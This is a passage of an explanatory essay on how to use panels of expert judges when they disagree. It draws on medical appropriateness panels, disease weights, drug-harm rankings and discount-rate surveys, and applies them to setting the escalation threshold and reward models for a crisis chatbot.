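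These differences are modest, but small differences in ratings can change a verdict. *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) compared a panel of only ophthalmologists with two panels that each mixed several specialties, one that met and one that worked by mail. All three rated 2,894 scenarios, and the researchers matched 1,020 real operations to those scenarios.

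| Panel | Scenarios rated inappropriate | Real operations rated appropriate | Real operations rated inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 0.4% | 92% | 0.1% |
| Several specialties, met in person | 6.6% | 92% | 1.9% |
| Several specialties, by mail | 7.3% | 70% | 3.5% |

The mixed panels rejected at least 16 times as many scenarios as the ophthalmologists did. But the ophthalmologists and the mixed panel that met in person both approved 92% of the real operations, probably because few real patients resembled the disputed scenarios. A panel's composition therefore matters most for unusual cases, so a developer who tested two panels only on typical conversations could miss the difference.

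The two mixed panels also disagreed with each other about the real operations, mostly because the mail panel rated 26% of them uncertain. That could be because its members never talked, or because of who was on it.

None of these studies shows who was right. Surgeons may rate an operation highly because they have seen it work, because they have built careers on it, or both. For a crisis chatbot, the nearest equivalent of the surgeons is the responders, who handle the cases it escalates. If responders also favor the service they provide, a panel of only responders would set *r* higher than a mixed panel would.

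### Ten experts and the burden of disease

The Global Burden of Disease study compares different illnesses by giving each a *disability weight*, from 0 for full health to 1 for death. A year with a condition weighted 0.2 counts as a fifth of a year of life lost, so the weights set trade-offs between diseases and affect which ones look most worth preventing. According to *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, a panel of public health experts set the original weights, for six broad classes of disability. For the 1996 version, a small group of health professionals compared options such as extending the lives of healthy people and extending those of people with a given condition.

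*Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* says that group had ten experts, who valued 483 health states. Critics objected to the method and to having so few experts judge on behalf of the whole world. *Estimating the effectiveness of a hospital's interventions in India* calls the panel's weights arbitrary and says readers soon found apparent inconsistencies in how the panel had derived them.

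The 2010 study asked the public instead. According to *Burden of Depressive Disorders by Country, Sex, Age, and Year*, 14,710 people took part in surveys in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 answered online. They read plain descriptions of two people with different health states, taken from a list of 220, and picked the healthier person. Later surveys brought the total to over 60,000.

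Some weights changed a lot. The weight for blindness fell from about 0.6 to about 0.2, which made preventing a year of blindness worth a third as much. These changes can't all be attributed to the use of a small, expert panel, because the question changed too. The 1996 group judged the value of preventing a condition, while most of the later questions asked who was healthier, and a blind person can be in excellent health.

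More than 31,000 people are enough to estimate an average precisely, so the 2010 weights don't have the small-panel problem. They may still be skewed, because the open online survey included only people who had internet access, read English, Spanish or Mandarin, and chose to answer. Most respondents had presumably never lived with most of the conditions they compared, so Mill might have preferred a smaller panel of people who had.

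### The drug-harms panel and its repeats

In 2010, David Nutt, Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips published a ranking of 20 drugs in *The Lancet*. The panel consisted of members of Britain's Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs and two invited specialists. In a one-day workshop, they scored each drug from 0 to 100 on 16 kinds of harm, nine to users and seven to other people, and combined the scores using swing weighting. Alcohol came first with 72 points, followed by heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54.

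Small changes to the weights wouldn't have changed the result. The panel gave harm to users 46% of the total weight, and given its scores, crack would have overtaken alcohol only if that had risen to nearly 70%. But Nutt had set up the committee after the government dismissed him as chair of its drugs advisory council, in a dispute over how dangerous illegal drugs were compared with alcohol. People who chose to join him probably shared some of his views.

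The best-known criticisms were about what the judges were asked, rather than who the judges were. Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson argued in 2011 that a single ranking of harm is a poor basis for deciding how strictly to control each drug. Rolles and Measham objected that the scores mix harm from the drug itself with harm from its being illegal, such as violence between dealers. A judge's scores can also differ greatly depending on whether she considers harm per user or harm to the whole country.

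Later panels mostly repeated the result. In a study published in 2015, forty experts from across the European Union scored alcohol at 72, heroin at 55 and crack at 50. Australian and New Zealand panels, whose results were published in 2019 and 2023, also ranked alcohol first. This is good evidence that the British ranking didn't result from who happened to attend the workshop.

The later panels' results are much weaker evidence against the critics, because those panels used the same method and nearly the same list of harms, and Nutt co-wrote the European and Australian studies. If the list counts some harm twice or mixes the harms of drugs with the harms of drug laws, every panel that uses it will repeat the mistake. A more demanding test would be to have a group that includes some of the critics write its own list.

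### When agreement is evidence

Suppose five judges all put *r* close to 20, and the developers want to know whether experienced people in general would do the same after careful thought. If the five trained together on a protocol that treats every warning sign as an emergency, they would probably agree whether or not their view is widely held. Say the chance of such agreement is 90% if the view is widely held and 60% if it comes only from their training. Their agreement then multiplies the odds that the view is widely held by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

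Now suppose the five are a psychiatrist, a crisis-line volunteer, a police officer, a former patient who resented being escalated, and a parent whose child's crisis went unnoticed. They would agree less often even if the view were widely held, say half the time, but perhaps only 5% of the time if it weren't. Their agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the view is widely held by 10. These percentages are invented, but agreement within a panel is weak evidence unless its members could have been expected to disagree.

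Developers who try to maximise agreement will tend to pick the wrong panel. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), which proposes a measure of agreement for people who label images, shows how this could happen. In simulations, adding annotators raised the score steeply at first and much less after about six to eight. But when the annotators belonged to two sizeable camps with different labelling conventions, such as three against three, the score fell noticeably, even below that of smaller groups. The lower score is accurate, because there is less consensus. A developer who then removed one camp would get a higher score but lose the only sign that a second convention existed.

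Before asking anyone for *r*, the crisis chatbot's developers could instead write down which judges they expect to answer high and which low, and why. If the former patient and the parent then both answer near 20, their agreement gives the developers evidence that five colleagues from one crisis line could not have provided.

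## When disagreement leaves no usable target

The judges' answers may still range from 2 to 40 after the developers have briefed them, asked them again weeks later and cleared up every misunderstanding they can find. The developers could still have a usable target. A target is *usable* if it is precise enough that the judges' remaining disagreement makes no material difference to what the chatbot should do. Most published tests instead measure how consistent the ratings are or how many judges agree.

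### Consistent ratings

The usual cut-offs for consistency are an ICC of 0.75 or an alpha of 0.80. A panel can meet them and still not give the developers a usable policy, because judges who agree about the chance of a crisis may hold different values of *r*.

A panel can also fail just because all the replies are about equally good, in which case it hardly matters which one the chatbot gives. The cut-offs don't help with *r* itself, because both measures need several items to compare and *r* is only one.

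### The RAND/UCLA rule

Other tests count how many judges are on each side. The best-developed one is part of the RAND/UCLA method, and *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) explains it in full. Panellists rate a procedure from 1 to 9 for each type of patient, first alone and then again after a meeting.

The meeting is meant to separate real disagreement from fatigue and misunderstanding, and nobody presses the panel to agree. If the first ratings are far apart, the moderator may ask whether the panelists were thinking of different patients. One heart panel had put patients with negative and inconclusive stress tests into a single category. When its members realised that they thought differently about the two groups, they split the category and rated each part.

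Under the classic rule, nine judges disagree if at least three rate the procedure from 1 to 3 and at least three rate it from 7 to 9. The threshold rises to four at each end for a panel of 11 to 13, and to five for a panel of 14 to 16. If the judges disagree, the method classes the procedure as "uncertain" for that type of patient, whatever the median. Otherwise, a median of 7 to 9 makes it appropriate, 4 to 6 uncertain, and 1 to 3 inappropriate.

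Researchers in Madrid later devised a continuous measure that works for a panel of any size:

1. Find the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings. With nine ratings in ascending order, the 30th percentile is *x*₃ + 0.4(*x*₄ − *x*₃) and the 70th is *x*₆ + 0.6(*x*₇ − *x*₆).
2. Subtract the first from the second to get the range, called the IPR.
3. Find the point halfway between the two percentiles. Its distance from 5, the middle of the scale, is the asymmetry.
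4. Calculate the largest range that still counts as agreement: IPRAS = 2.35 + 1.5 × asymmetry.
5. Divide the IPR by the IPRAS. The judges disagree if the result is above 1.

Later studies, such as *Development of prescribing indicators related to opioid-related harm*, call the result the *disagreement index*. The formula allows a wider range when the ratings lean towards one end of the scale, because judges whose ratings range from 1 to 5 disagree less than judges whose ratings range from 3 to 7.

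Suppose nine judges rate whether the chatbot should escalate a conversation with a user who has given away a pet and won't say why. The second column shows what happens if one judge changes a rating from 3 to 4.

| | 2, 2, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 2, 2, 4, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 30th percentile | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| 70th percentile | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| IPR | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Asymmetry | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| IPRAS | 3.10 | 3.55 |
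| Disagreement index | 1.35 | 1.01 |
| Classic rule | Disagreement | No disagreement |

The median is 7 in both columns. When one judge changes a rating by a single point, the classic rule's classification changes from "uncertain" to "appropriate", while the index falls but stays just above 1. Fitch and colleagues claimed that smoothing this border was one of the index's advantages.

The index still rests on a convention. The Madrid group chose 2.35 and 1.5 because those values best reproduced the classic rule, and in a first test the two methods gave different results for only 96 of 5,566 scenarios. RAND's researchers had arrived at the classic rule by trying several definitions on their data. Under one stricter definition, judges disagreed only if one gave a 1 and another gave a 9, so the nine judges above would not count as disagreeing.

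A verdict of "uncertain" is also less useful to a chatbot than to a doctor, who can examine the patient and decide. The chatbot has to either escalate the conversation or hold back. The rule also ignores how often a scenario comes up, so disagreement about twenty kinds of conversation that almost never happen counts as much as disagreement about twenty common ones.

### Cut-offs in Delphi studies

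Delphi studies most often define consensus as a minimum percentage of experts who agree. Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014), in *Defining consensus*, reviewed a random sample of 100 such studies from 2000 to 2009. About 98 claimed to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it, 64 of them in advance. Twenty-five studies used percentage agreement, with a median cut-off of 75%. A Chinese survey of 30 experts on treating trapped nerves in the neck used 70%.

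Four of the five crisis judges would have to agree to reach 75%. Four would hold back whenever the chance of a crisis is below 4.8%, and four would escalate whenever it is above 25%, so by this rule the panel lacks a consensus only between those limits. But the rule gives a dissenter's objection the same weight however much she thinks is at stake. A hundred conversations with a 4% chance contain about four crises. The dissenter, whose *r* is 40, considers missing them as bad as 160 needless escalations, and escalating all hundred conversations would cause only 96.

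Panels can also pass a consensus test because their members conform easily. In a simulation of nine measures of Delphi consensus, the experts' readiness to conform had a large effect on seven. The interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the answers) was one of the two exceptions, but it depended more than any other measure on the number of experts.

### Whether the disagreement changes the decision

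A more direct test is to work out what each judge's answer would make the chatbot do. None of the five answers would make it escalate when the chance of a crisis is below 2.4%, and all of them would when it is above 33.3%. The disagreement affects only conversations between those two figures. If there are few of these, the panel has settled most of the policy without agreeing on a number.

Suppose the service handles 10,000 conversations a day. The made-up day described earlier accounts for 850 of them, and the other 9,150 each have a 0.1% chance of being a crisis. The judges all want to escalate the 50 conversations with a 40% chance and to leave the 9,150 alone. They split over the remaining 800, each of which has a 5% or 10% chance.

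The panel has settled 92% of the conversations, but the disputed 8% contain about 50 of the day's 79 crises. Developers should therefore assess what is at stake in the disputed band as well as the number of conversations in it.

The number of conversations in the band depends partly on how well the chatbot can predict, so improving its predictions may take less effort than another round of argument. Suppose asking the user one more question would divide the 200 conversations with a 10% chance into 45 with a 40% chance and 155 with a chance of about 1.3%. All five judges would escalate the first group and none would escalate the second, without anyone changing their mind about *r*.

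*Methodologies of Uncertainty* gives similar advice about economists' dispute over catastrophic climate change. It argues that some economists wrongly treat the dispute as one that data or better technique could settle, and that they would make more progress by looking for policies on which the two sides differ.

### The smallest worst loss

For policies with more than one threshold or weight, the developers need a general version of the test. A judge's *loss* from a policy is the harm it does by her weights, minus the harm her favourite policy does by the same weights. For each policy, the developers find the largest loss for any judge. They choose the policy for which this is smallest, a rule decision theorists call *minimax regret*, and ask whether that loss is tolerable.

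The table applies it to the three policies for the made-up day. Losses are in needless escalations, and the percentages compare each loss with the judge's loss from the policy she likes least.

| Judge's *r* | Escalate the 40% group only | 40% and 10% groups | All three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 140 (22%) | 650 (100%) |
| 3 | 0 | 120 (20%) | 600 (100%) |
| 5 | 0 | 80 (16%) | 500 (100%) |
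| 20 | 250 (100%) | 30 (12%) | 0 |
| 40 | 1,250 (100%) | 630 (50%) | 0 |

The worst losses are 1,250, 630 and 650, so the rule selects the middle policy by a narrow margin. By the strictest judge's weights, a loss of 630 needless escalations is as bad as missing about 16 more crises every day with nothing in return. That is hard to call tolerable, so on these figures the panel has not given the developers a usable target.

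The rule's result depends on the choice of units, as the arithmetic mean's does. If the developers count losses in missed crises, the lenient judges' losses look larger, and the rule picks the 40% group only. The percentages avoid this and clearly favour the middle policy, but they depend on which policies are on the list. Adding the option of never escalating anyone would cut the strictest judge's 50% to 31%, because she would then be comparing the middle policy with something much worse.

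A judge can also move the result by exaggerating. If the strictest judge said 400 instead of 40, her loss from the middle policy would be 11,430, and under the rule the chatbot would escalate all three groups. The test's reliability therefore depends on how well each preference was checked beforehand.

Deciding what loss is tolerable is a value judgment, but so was choosing 0.80, 75% and 2.35 for the other tests, and those numbers are much harder to connect to anything that happens to a user. A critic could still object that the test assumes the agreement it is supposed to look for. But the developers can at least describe a loss in terms of missed crises and ask the judges, before anyone knows the result, how large a loss they would accept.

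The second half of the objection is too strong, because judges can disagree about the tolerance and still agree on the verdict. If the most each judge would accept ranges from 5 to 50 needless escalations a day, they would all accept a worst loss of 2 and reject one of 630. They would disagree about a worst loss of 20, and in that case the objection would hold and the test would settle nothing.

### One wide cluster or two camps

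The nine judges who rated the conversation about the pet gave 2, 2, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9. A panel that gave each rating from 1 to 9 once would have nearly the same disagreement index (1.36, compared with 1.35) and a standard deviation that is also about 2.6. But the judges of the pet conversation form two camps with nobody in the middle, while the other panel forms a single wide cluster.

In the cluster, a rating of 5 has other ratings close to it on both sides. The judges may differ only in degree, and asking more people would locate the centre more precisely. A compromise near 5 would be close to what several of them want.

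The camps' average of 5.6 does not represent any judge's view. Asking more people would confirm that there are two groups, but the middle of the combined answers would depend on how many people the developers recruited from each group. If someone who says 3 replaced the judge who says 9, the camps' median would drop from 7 to 4. The same replacement would lower the cluster's median only from 5 to 4.

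If the judges' answers form one wide cluster, the developers can reasonably look for a central value and test whether it is good enough. If the judges split into two camps, the developers should first find out why, and keep the two answers separate until they know whether both camps could accept something in between.

Five answers are too few for the developers to tell whether the crisis judges form two camps or one widely spread group. Five people drawn at random from one such group will often leave a gap as large as the one between 5 and 20. It would be better evidence of two camps if the three low judges all gave one reason and the two high judges gave another.

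### What economists say about the distant future

The largest attempts to set a trade-off weight by asking experts concern the *social discount rate*, which is how much less a benefit is worth for each year it lies in the future. Small differences in the rate have large effects over long periods. For example, £1 in 100 years is worth about fifty times as much today at a rate of 1% as at 5% (Freeman and Groom, 2014, *Positively gamma discounting*).

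For *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Weitzman emailed people with doctorates in economics to ask what real interest rate (the rate after inflation) should be used to discount the costs and benefits of projects against climate change. The 2,160 economists who answered gave rates from −3% to 27%, with a mean of about 4% and a median of 3%. He invited them to give a "gut feeling", so many of the answers would fail the check for time to reflect.

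Weitzman didn't pick one of these rates. He worked out what each economist's rate implied that a future pound was worth, and averaged those values. If economist *i* gives the rate *dᵢ*, the combined rate *D* for a benefit *H* years away satisfies

exp(−*H* × *D*) = the average of exp(−*H* × *dᵢ*)

Freeman and Groom show the effect with two economists, who recommend discount rates of 1% and 7%. The combined rate is 4% for a benefit next year but only 1.7% for a benefit in 100 years. The first economist values a pound received in 100 years at 37p today and the second at about a tenth of a penny, so the average of 18p comes almost entirely from the first. With the full survey, the combined rate falls from 4% at one year to 2.4% at 100 years and 1.3% at 400. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) describes the very long run as a dictatorship of the patient.

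This has influenced government policy. By 2014 the British, French, Norwegian and Danish governments all recommended discount rates that decline over time, according to Freeman and Groom.

For *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) chose their experts more narrowly. They invited 627 people who had published on discounting in leading economics journals, and analysed 197 responses, 185 of which gave numbers. They asked what discount rate an international organisation should use for a global public project that affects future generations, with the benefits already adjusted for risk. They also asked for the lowest and highest rates each expert would be comfortable recommending.

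The recommended rates ranged from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2% and a mean of 2.27%. But 77% of the experts could accept 2%, and 92% could accept some rate between 1% and 3%. The survey looks more like one wide cluster than the two camps the public argument had suggested, since 61% of the experts recommended a rate between Nicholas Stern's 1.4% and William Nordhaus's 4.5%.

The crisis chatbot's developers could also ask each judge for a range of acceptable ratios. If the judge who answered 2 could accept anything up to 10, and the judge who answered 40 could accept anything down to 8, a ratio of 9 might satisfy the whole panel.

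Two experts among the 92% who both accept "something between 1% and 3%" could still disagree sevenfold about the value of a project that pays off in a century. At 1%, £1 in 100 years is worth about 37p today, and at 3% it is worth 5p. For a project that pays off in five years, the difference would be about a tenth.

Freeman and Groom found the same thing for real projects when they compared Weitzman's declining rates with the much flatter ones that result from treating the economists' answers as forecasts. Weitzman's rates tripled the estimated cost of emitting a ton of carbon, but raised the estimated cost of dismantling Britain's closed nuclear power stations by only about a fifth. When they moved the dismantling 50 years into the future, that gap grew to 175%. The economists' disagreement was the same each time, so whether it left a usable target depended on the project.

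### Votes and probabilities

Weitzman's formula is right for a planner who believes that one of the rates is correct and that each economist is equally likely to have named it. The main objection is that this belief doesn't fit a disagreement about values. If economists differ over how much people alive today owe to people born in 2200, the share who favour 1% is something like a count of votes, not the probability that 1% is correct.

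Freeman and Groom explain why the distinction matters in practice. If the economists were forecasting future interest rates, their errors would partly cancel, so a large survey would leave the planner with much less uncertainty than the spread of answers suggests. Even if the 2,160 economists provided only as much information as 12 independent forecasters, the combined rate at 400 years would be 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under Weitzman's method. If the economists were stating values, surveying more of them would only measure their disagreement more accurately.

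So the whole spread belongs in the formula only if the answers express values, and then the formula has to be defended as a way of combining people's preferences, not as a response to uncertainty about a fact. Heal and Millner (2014), in *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy*, offer such a defence. They consider the discount rate an ethical choice on which many opinions are legitimate, and argue that combining those opinions efficiently also gives a rate that declines towards the lowest in the group. Gollier (2014), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, replies that no social preference within the standard framework supports Weitzman's rule in general. A majority vote would give the median rate at every horizon, with no decline.

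Drupp and colleagues found that about 80% of experts thought the rate should depend both on justice towards future generations and on forecasts of financial returns. Experts who gave all the weight to justice recommended rates about two percentage points lower than those who gave all of it to forecasts. A planner who has only the final rates can't separate the influence of justice from that of forecasts. Even agreement on a rate can hide different reasons. In a later survey, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, philosophers as a group also strongly supported 2%.

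The crisis chatbot's developers would be following Weitzman's approach if they gave each of the five answers a one-in-five chance of being the true *r*. If they count each missed crisis as *r* needless escalations and minimise the expected total, they should use 14, the arithmetic mean again. This might appeal to somebody who believes there is a morally correct *r* but is uncertain what it is. But they would still need a reason to think that the five answers are equally likely to be correct and that no other value could be, even though the five judges may share the same mistakes.

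### Acting only where people agree

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should follow what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, but only where those idealised wishes cohere. The system would act only when there was little disagreement between people and little *spread*, his term for uncertainty about what a single person's idealised wishes would be. In an easy case from the later summary by Yudkowsky and others, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, nearly everyone would probably want to avoid being turned into paperclips.

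Nobody can compute idealised wishes. The five judges' considered preferences are a very modest substitute, and these agree below 2.4% and above 33.3%. Between those limits, a chatbot that acts only when the judges agree would hold back. The lenient judges want that, but the strict judges consider it a missed crisis, so holding back is less cautious than it may look. The proposal works best if everyone can accept the result of doing nothing, and the judges disagree about whether that result is acceptable.

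## What can be done without a single target

Developers who find no usable target should first check that they have tried the right remedy: more detailed cases if the judges pictured different users, centring the scores if some judges score every reply lower than others do, and more judges if one extra answer could easily change the median.

None of this resolves a framework disagreement, because adding judges would show only how many people hold each view. Somebody still has to choose which view the chatbot follows. The developers can reduce the number of cases that depend on that choice, or hand the choice to someone with a better claim to make it.

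### Acting only where all the judges agree

The system could act alone when every judge would do the same thing, and pass every other case to a person. In the made-up service with 10,000 conversations a day, that would leave 800 a day for people to decide.

For the crisis chatbot, passing a conversation to a responder *is* escalation, so sending all 800 to responders would just be the strict judges' policy. Instead, a reviewer has to read each conversation without contacting the user. At five minutes each, 800 reviews take about 67 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than eight people. A reviewer may notice something the chatbot missed, and that may move the chance of a crisis out of the disputed range. If the chance stays in that range, she has to decide by her own *r*, so the outcome depends on who is on shift.

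Other tasks may leave even more decisions to people. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of misinformation in which three professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the links they checked.

Unanimity also gets rarer as the panel grows. If each judge independently has a 90% chance of giving the usual answer, five judges all agree in about 59% of cases and twenty in about 12%. So a developer who recruits more judges to make the panel more representative gets a system that can do less by itself. Requiring only 90% agreement would let the system do more, but it would sometimes override the few judges who object.

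### A cautious default

Developers can also have the chatbot do the cautious thing whenever the judges disagree, but they have to say which harm it should avoid, because either escalating or holding back could be called cautious. Escalating all 800 disputed conversations catches 50 crises and causes 750 needless escalations. Holding back spares those 750 people an unwanted intervention but misses the crises. Escalating them all does less harm than holding back only if *r* is above 15, so developers who choose a default are in effect judging whether *r* is above or below 15.

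OpenAI has a default of this kind in its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Developers and users can't override the highest-ranking rules, and OpenAI (2025) instructs the model to default to inaction if two of them conflict. That makes sense because most of these rules are prohibitions, which a model will rarely break by doing nothing. The same default wouldn't help the crisis chatbot, whose strict judges don't regard holding back as safe.

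A third action that both sides can tolerate is often a better default. The chatbot could ask the user whether they are safe and give them a crisis number. The strict judges would probably think this worse than alerting a responder but much better than nothing, and the lenient judges would think it only slightly worse than the option they prefer. The user's answer might also show whether a responder is needed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes similar guidance, which favours reversible steps and avoiding bad surprises when a model's actions have side effects.

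### Keeping a range of weights

The developers could keep the whole range of *r* and work out what the chatbot would do at each value. On the made-up day, which has about 79 crises, the judges' answers from 2 to 40 lead to only three policies.

| *r* | Conversations escalated | Crises caught | Needless escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 9 | 40% group | 20 | 30 |
| 9 to 19 | 40% and 10% groups | 40 | 210 |
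| 19 to 999 | 40%, 10% and 5% groups | 70 | 780 |

Whoever makes the final choice only has to pick a row. A judge who is unsure between 10 and 15 doesn't need to choose between them, because both give the same policy. The developers can also make *r* a setting, so a city service and a remote clinic can use the same estimates of risk with different thresholds.

The drawback is that someone still has to choose a value from the range. The people running a busy service may never change the setting, so the default needs as much thought as a single target would. The rows also depend on how well the chatbot predicts and what kinds of conversations it gets, so the developers would have to recalculate them for each service.

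### Declared frameworks and personal models

Developers can also train a separate reward model for each view. The judges describe their frameworks before they score anything, and the developers group judges who describe the same one and train a model on each group's scores. A clinic could then choose between a model that puts immediate safety first and one that gives the most weight to whether the user goes on to seek help, two of the outlooks that Jafari and colleagues found among the psychiatrists they studied.

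The developers should check that each declared framework predicts its judges' scores on new replies, since experts can be wrong about their own criteria. They also need several judges for each framework, because with only one, a model can't separate the framework from that judge's personal habits.

There is some evidence that a model can learn one person's standard. For *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) collected 3,109 scores on 307 product ideas that language models had generated from patents. Between 4 and 12 experts in each of three technical fields scored the ideas on qualities such as technical validity and market size. They often agreed poorly on exact scores. Among the language technology experts, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from −0.23 for whether businesses need the product to 0.48 for market size.

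Hirota and colleagues report more agreement on coarse selection, meaning which ideas each expert scored above their own median. They measured it with *Jaccard similarity*, the number of ideas both experts picked divided by the number at least one of them picked. Unlike alpha, Jaccard similarity doesn't correct for chance. If two experts each picked half the ideas at random, a quarter of the ideas would be on both lists and three-quarters on at least one, giving a similarity of about 0.33. Some reported values, such as 0.33 and 0.42, are close to that, while others, such as 0.71, are well above it. The experts probably agreed somewhat on which ideas were better, but less than a direct comparison of the two measures suggests.

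The researchers then gave language models up to nine scored examples and asked them to predict an expert's score for another idea. A personal model received examples scored by that expert, and a pooled model received examples scored by other experts. For one idea about medical-records software, the expert gave a 2 for innovativeness, the personal model predicted a 2, and the pooled model predicted a 4.

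For most qualities and model sizes, the personal models matched the expert's scores better, possibly just because they learned how strict the expert was. A better test is how many ideas in the expert's top half are also in the model's top half, because strictness doesn't affect the ranking.

| Quality | Pooled examples | Expert's own examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.594 | 0.638 |
| Technical validity | 0.455 | 0.621 |
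| Innovativeness | 0.681 | 0.560 |
| Competitive advantage | 0.660 | 0.638 |
| Need | 0.611 | 0.619 |
| Market size | 0.486 | 0.667 |

A model that ranked the ideas at random would get about 0.5, so even 0.667 is only moderately better than chance, and the models only partly learned the experts' standards. An expert's own examples helped a lot with technical validity and market size, but did worse than pooled examples on innovativeness. That may be because the experts agreed relatively well about innovativeness, with an alpha of 0.33 in one field and 0.46 in another, so their colleagues' scores were nearly as informative as their own.

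Better models would still not show whose standard should govern. The study judged each personal model by how well it reproduced one expert's scores, so a model that exactly copied a careless expert would have received top marks. If the crisis chatbot's developers trained accurate models of the judge who answered 2 and the judge who answered 40, they would know that both judges apply stable standards, but they would have no more reason than before to follow either one. Sales might eventually show which expert was better at picking products, but there is no such test for *r*.

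### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues' 2022 system was an early attempt to make developers choose openly whose views count. It classified toxic comments online, and worked as follows:

1. A model learns to predict how each person who labelled the training data would rate a new comment.
2. The developer decides who should sit on the jury, for example six men and six women, split evenly between four racial groups.
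3. The system repeatedly draws people at random to fill those seats and averages their predicted ratings.
4. It takes the median of these averages as the verdict.

Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries with 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the original dataset implied. Their juries changed 14% of the classifications. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on pooled labels. The system could also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a verdict, so a developer could see when the result depended on one or two jurors.

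The 14% figure shows that the choice of jury mattered, but not that the new classifications were better. Whoever assigns the seats has much the same power as whoever sets *r*. The jurors never deliberate or even see the comment, because the system only predicts how they would rate it.

### Reward models that split as the judges do

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that, unlike jury learning, doesn't require a record of who gave each answer. It trains several reward models and gives each a weight. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of replies, the combined weight of the models that score one reply higher equals the share of judges who prefer that reply.

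In the earlier example, three judges ranked the replies A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A. A single reward model had to put either A or B first. Two models, one for each ranking, weighted 60% and 40%, reproduce the judges' split exactly: 60% for A over B, 60% for A over C, and 100% for B over C.

For real data, Halpern's group measures the error of a set as

error = average of (models' share − judges' share)²

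They prove that no efficient method can always find a set with zero error, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. But a fairly small set can come close. Suppose the developers could pick *k* judges at random and build a perfect model of each. If a share *p* of all judges prefers reply A, the expected squared gap between *p* and the share among the chosen judges is *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*, which is never more than 1/(4*k*). With 25 models, the expected error is therefore at most 0.01, or a typical gap of at most 10 percentage points, however many judges there are.

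In experiments, the sets had lower error than the best possible single reward model. A single model is easy to beat, because it can only put all its weight on one side. If judges split 60 to 40, its error is at least 40 percentage points.

A calibrated set could still contain a model with extreme views. Halpern's group proves that developers can remove the worst outliers without losing all calibration, but the guarantee can be weak. Suppose the typical gap is 5 percentage points and even the most representative possible model would disagree with the judges 10% of the time. One version of the guarantee then covers only models that disagree with them more than 80% of the time, and removing those models could widen the typical gap to 30 points.

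The models also may not match any real judge's preferences. Suppose the judges split evenly between wanting warm and brisk replies, and also between wanting quick and slow handovers. If nobody recorded who gave which answers, the developers can't tell whether the judges who want warmth also want quick handovers, so a model labelled "warm and quick" might describe nobody. Developers with five judges can easily avoid this by keeping each judge's answers together.

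### Letting somebody else choose

Users can make some of these choices themselves. In its account of the Model Spec, OpenAI separates hard rules from defaults, which apply until a user or developer asks for something else. Defaults suit a disagreement about warmth and brevity, because the user has to read the reply and can easily ask for a different one. They suit *r* less well, because someone in a crisis may not be able to make a considered choice, and escalating their conversation may delay help for others. Users could state a preference in advance, but they might want something different in a crisis.

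Another option is to ask the public. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each participant read between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot on subjects where people's values differ. For each request, they ranked four possible replies, explained their ranking, and rated criteria for a good reply.

OpenAI had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. The company acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it applied the Spec, so the 80% partly reflects that training. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

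A researcher and a language model separately drafted changes to the Spec, and internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to a summary in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), the company clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience about any topic or politician, as long as the content doesn't exploit particular people's characteristics to manipulate them.

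OpenAI kept two restrictions that many participants wanted to relax. It continued to restrict political content tailored to particular people because of the risk of large-scale targeting. It supported allowing erotica for consenting adults in principle, but put this off until it had better safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives a similar account and points out that OpenAI kept the final say.

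The reviewers had some good reasons to overrule participants, who had ranked individual replies and may not have thought about mass manipulation. But because participants ranked replies, the survey couldn't set a trade-off like *r*. OpenAI says that participants didn't weigh one principle against another and that it never checked the final proposals with them. It also focused on preferences that participants shared, and left to future research the cases where no single default would satisfy everyone.

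There doesn't seem to have been a second public round on the Spec, but Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) returned to the same project in *CoVal* and released the criteria that participants had rated or written for 986 requests. The full version includes criteria that conflict, while the core version has at most four compatible ones per request. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

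They then asked 982 people, 685 of them from the original survey, to rank new replies to 140 of the requests. People preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, while the scores matched the crowd's average order on about 75% of pairs, so the criteria predicted the average ranking better than individual rankings. The participants were testing the criteria, not voting on changes to the Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes an August update on topics including conversations with teenagers and false premises, and mentions no new consultation.

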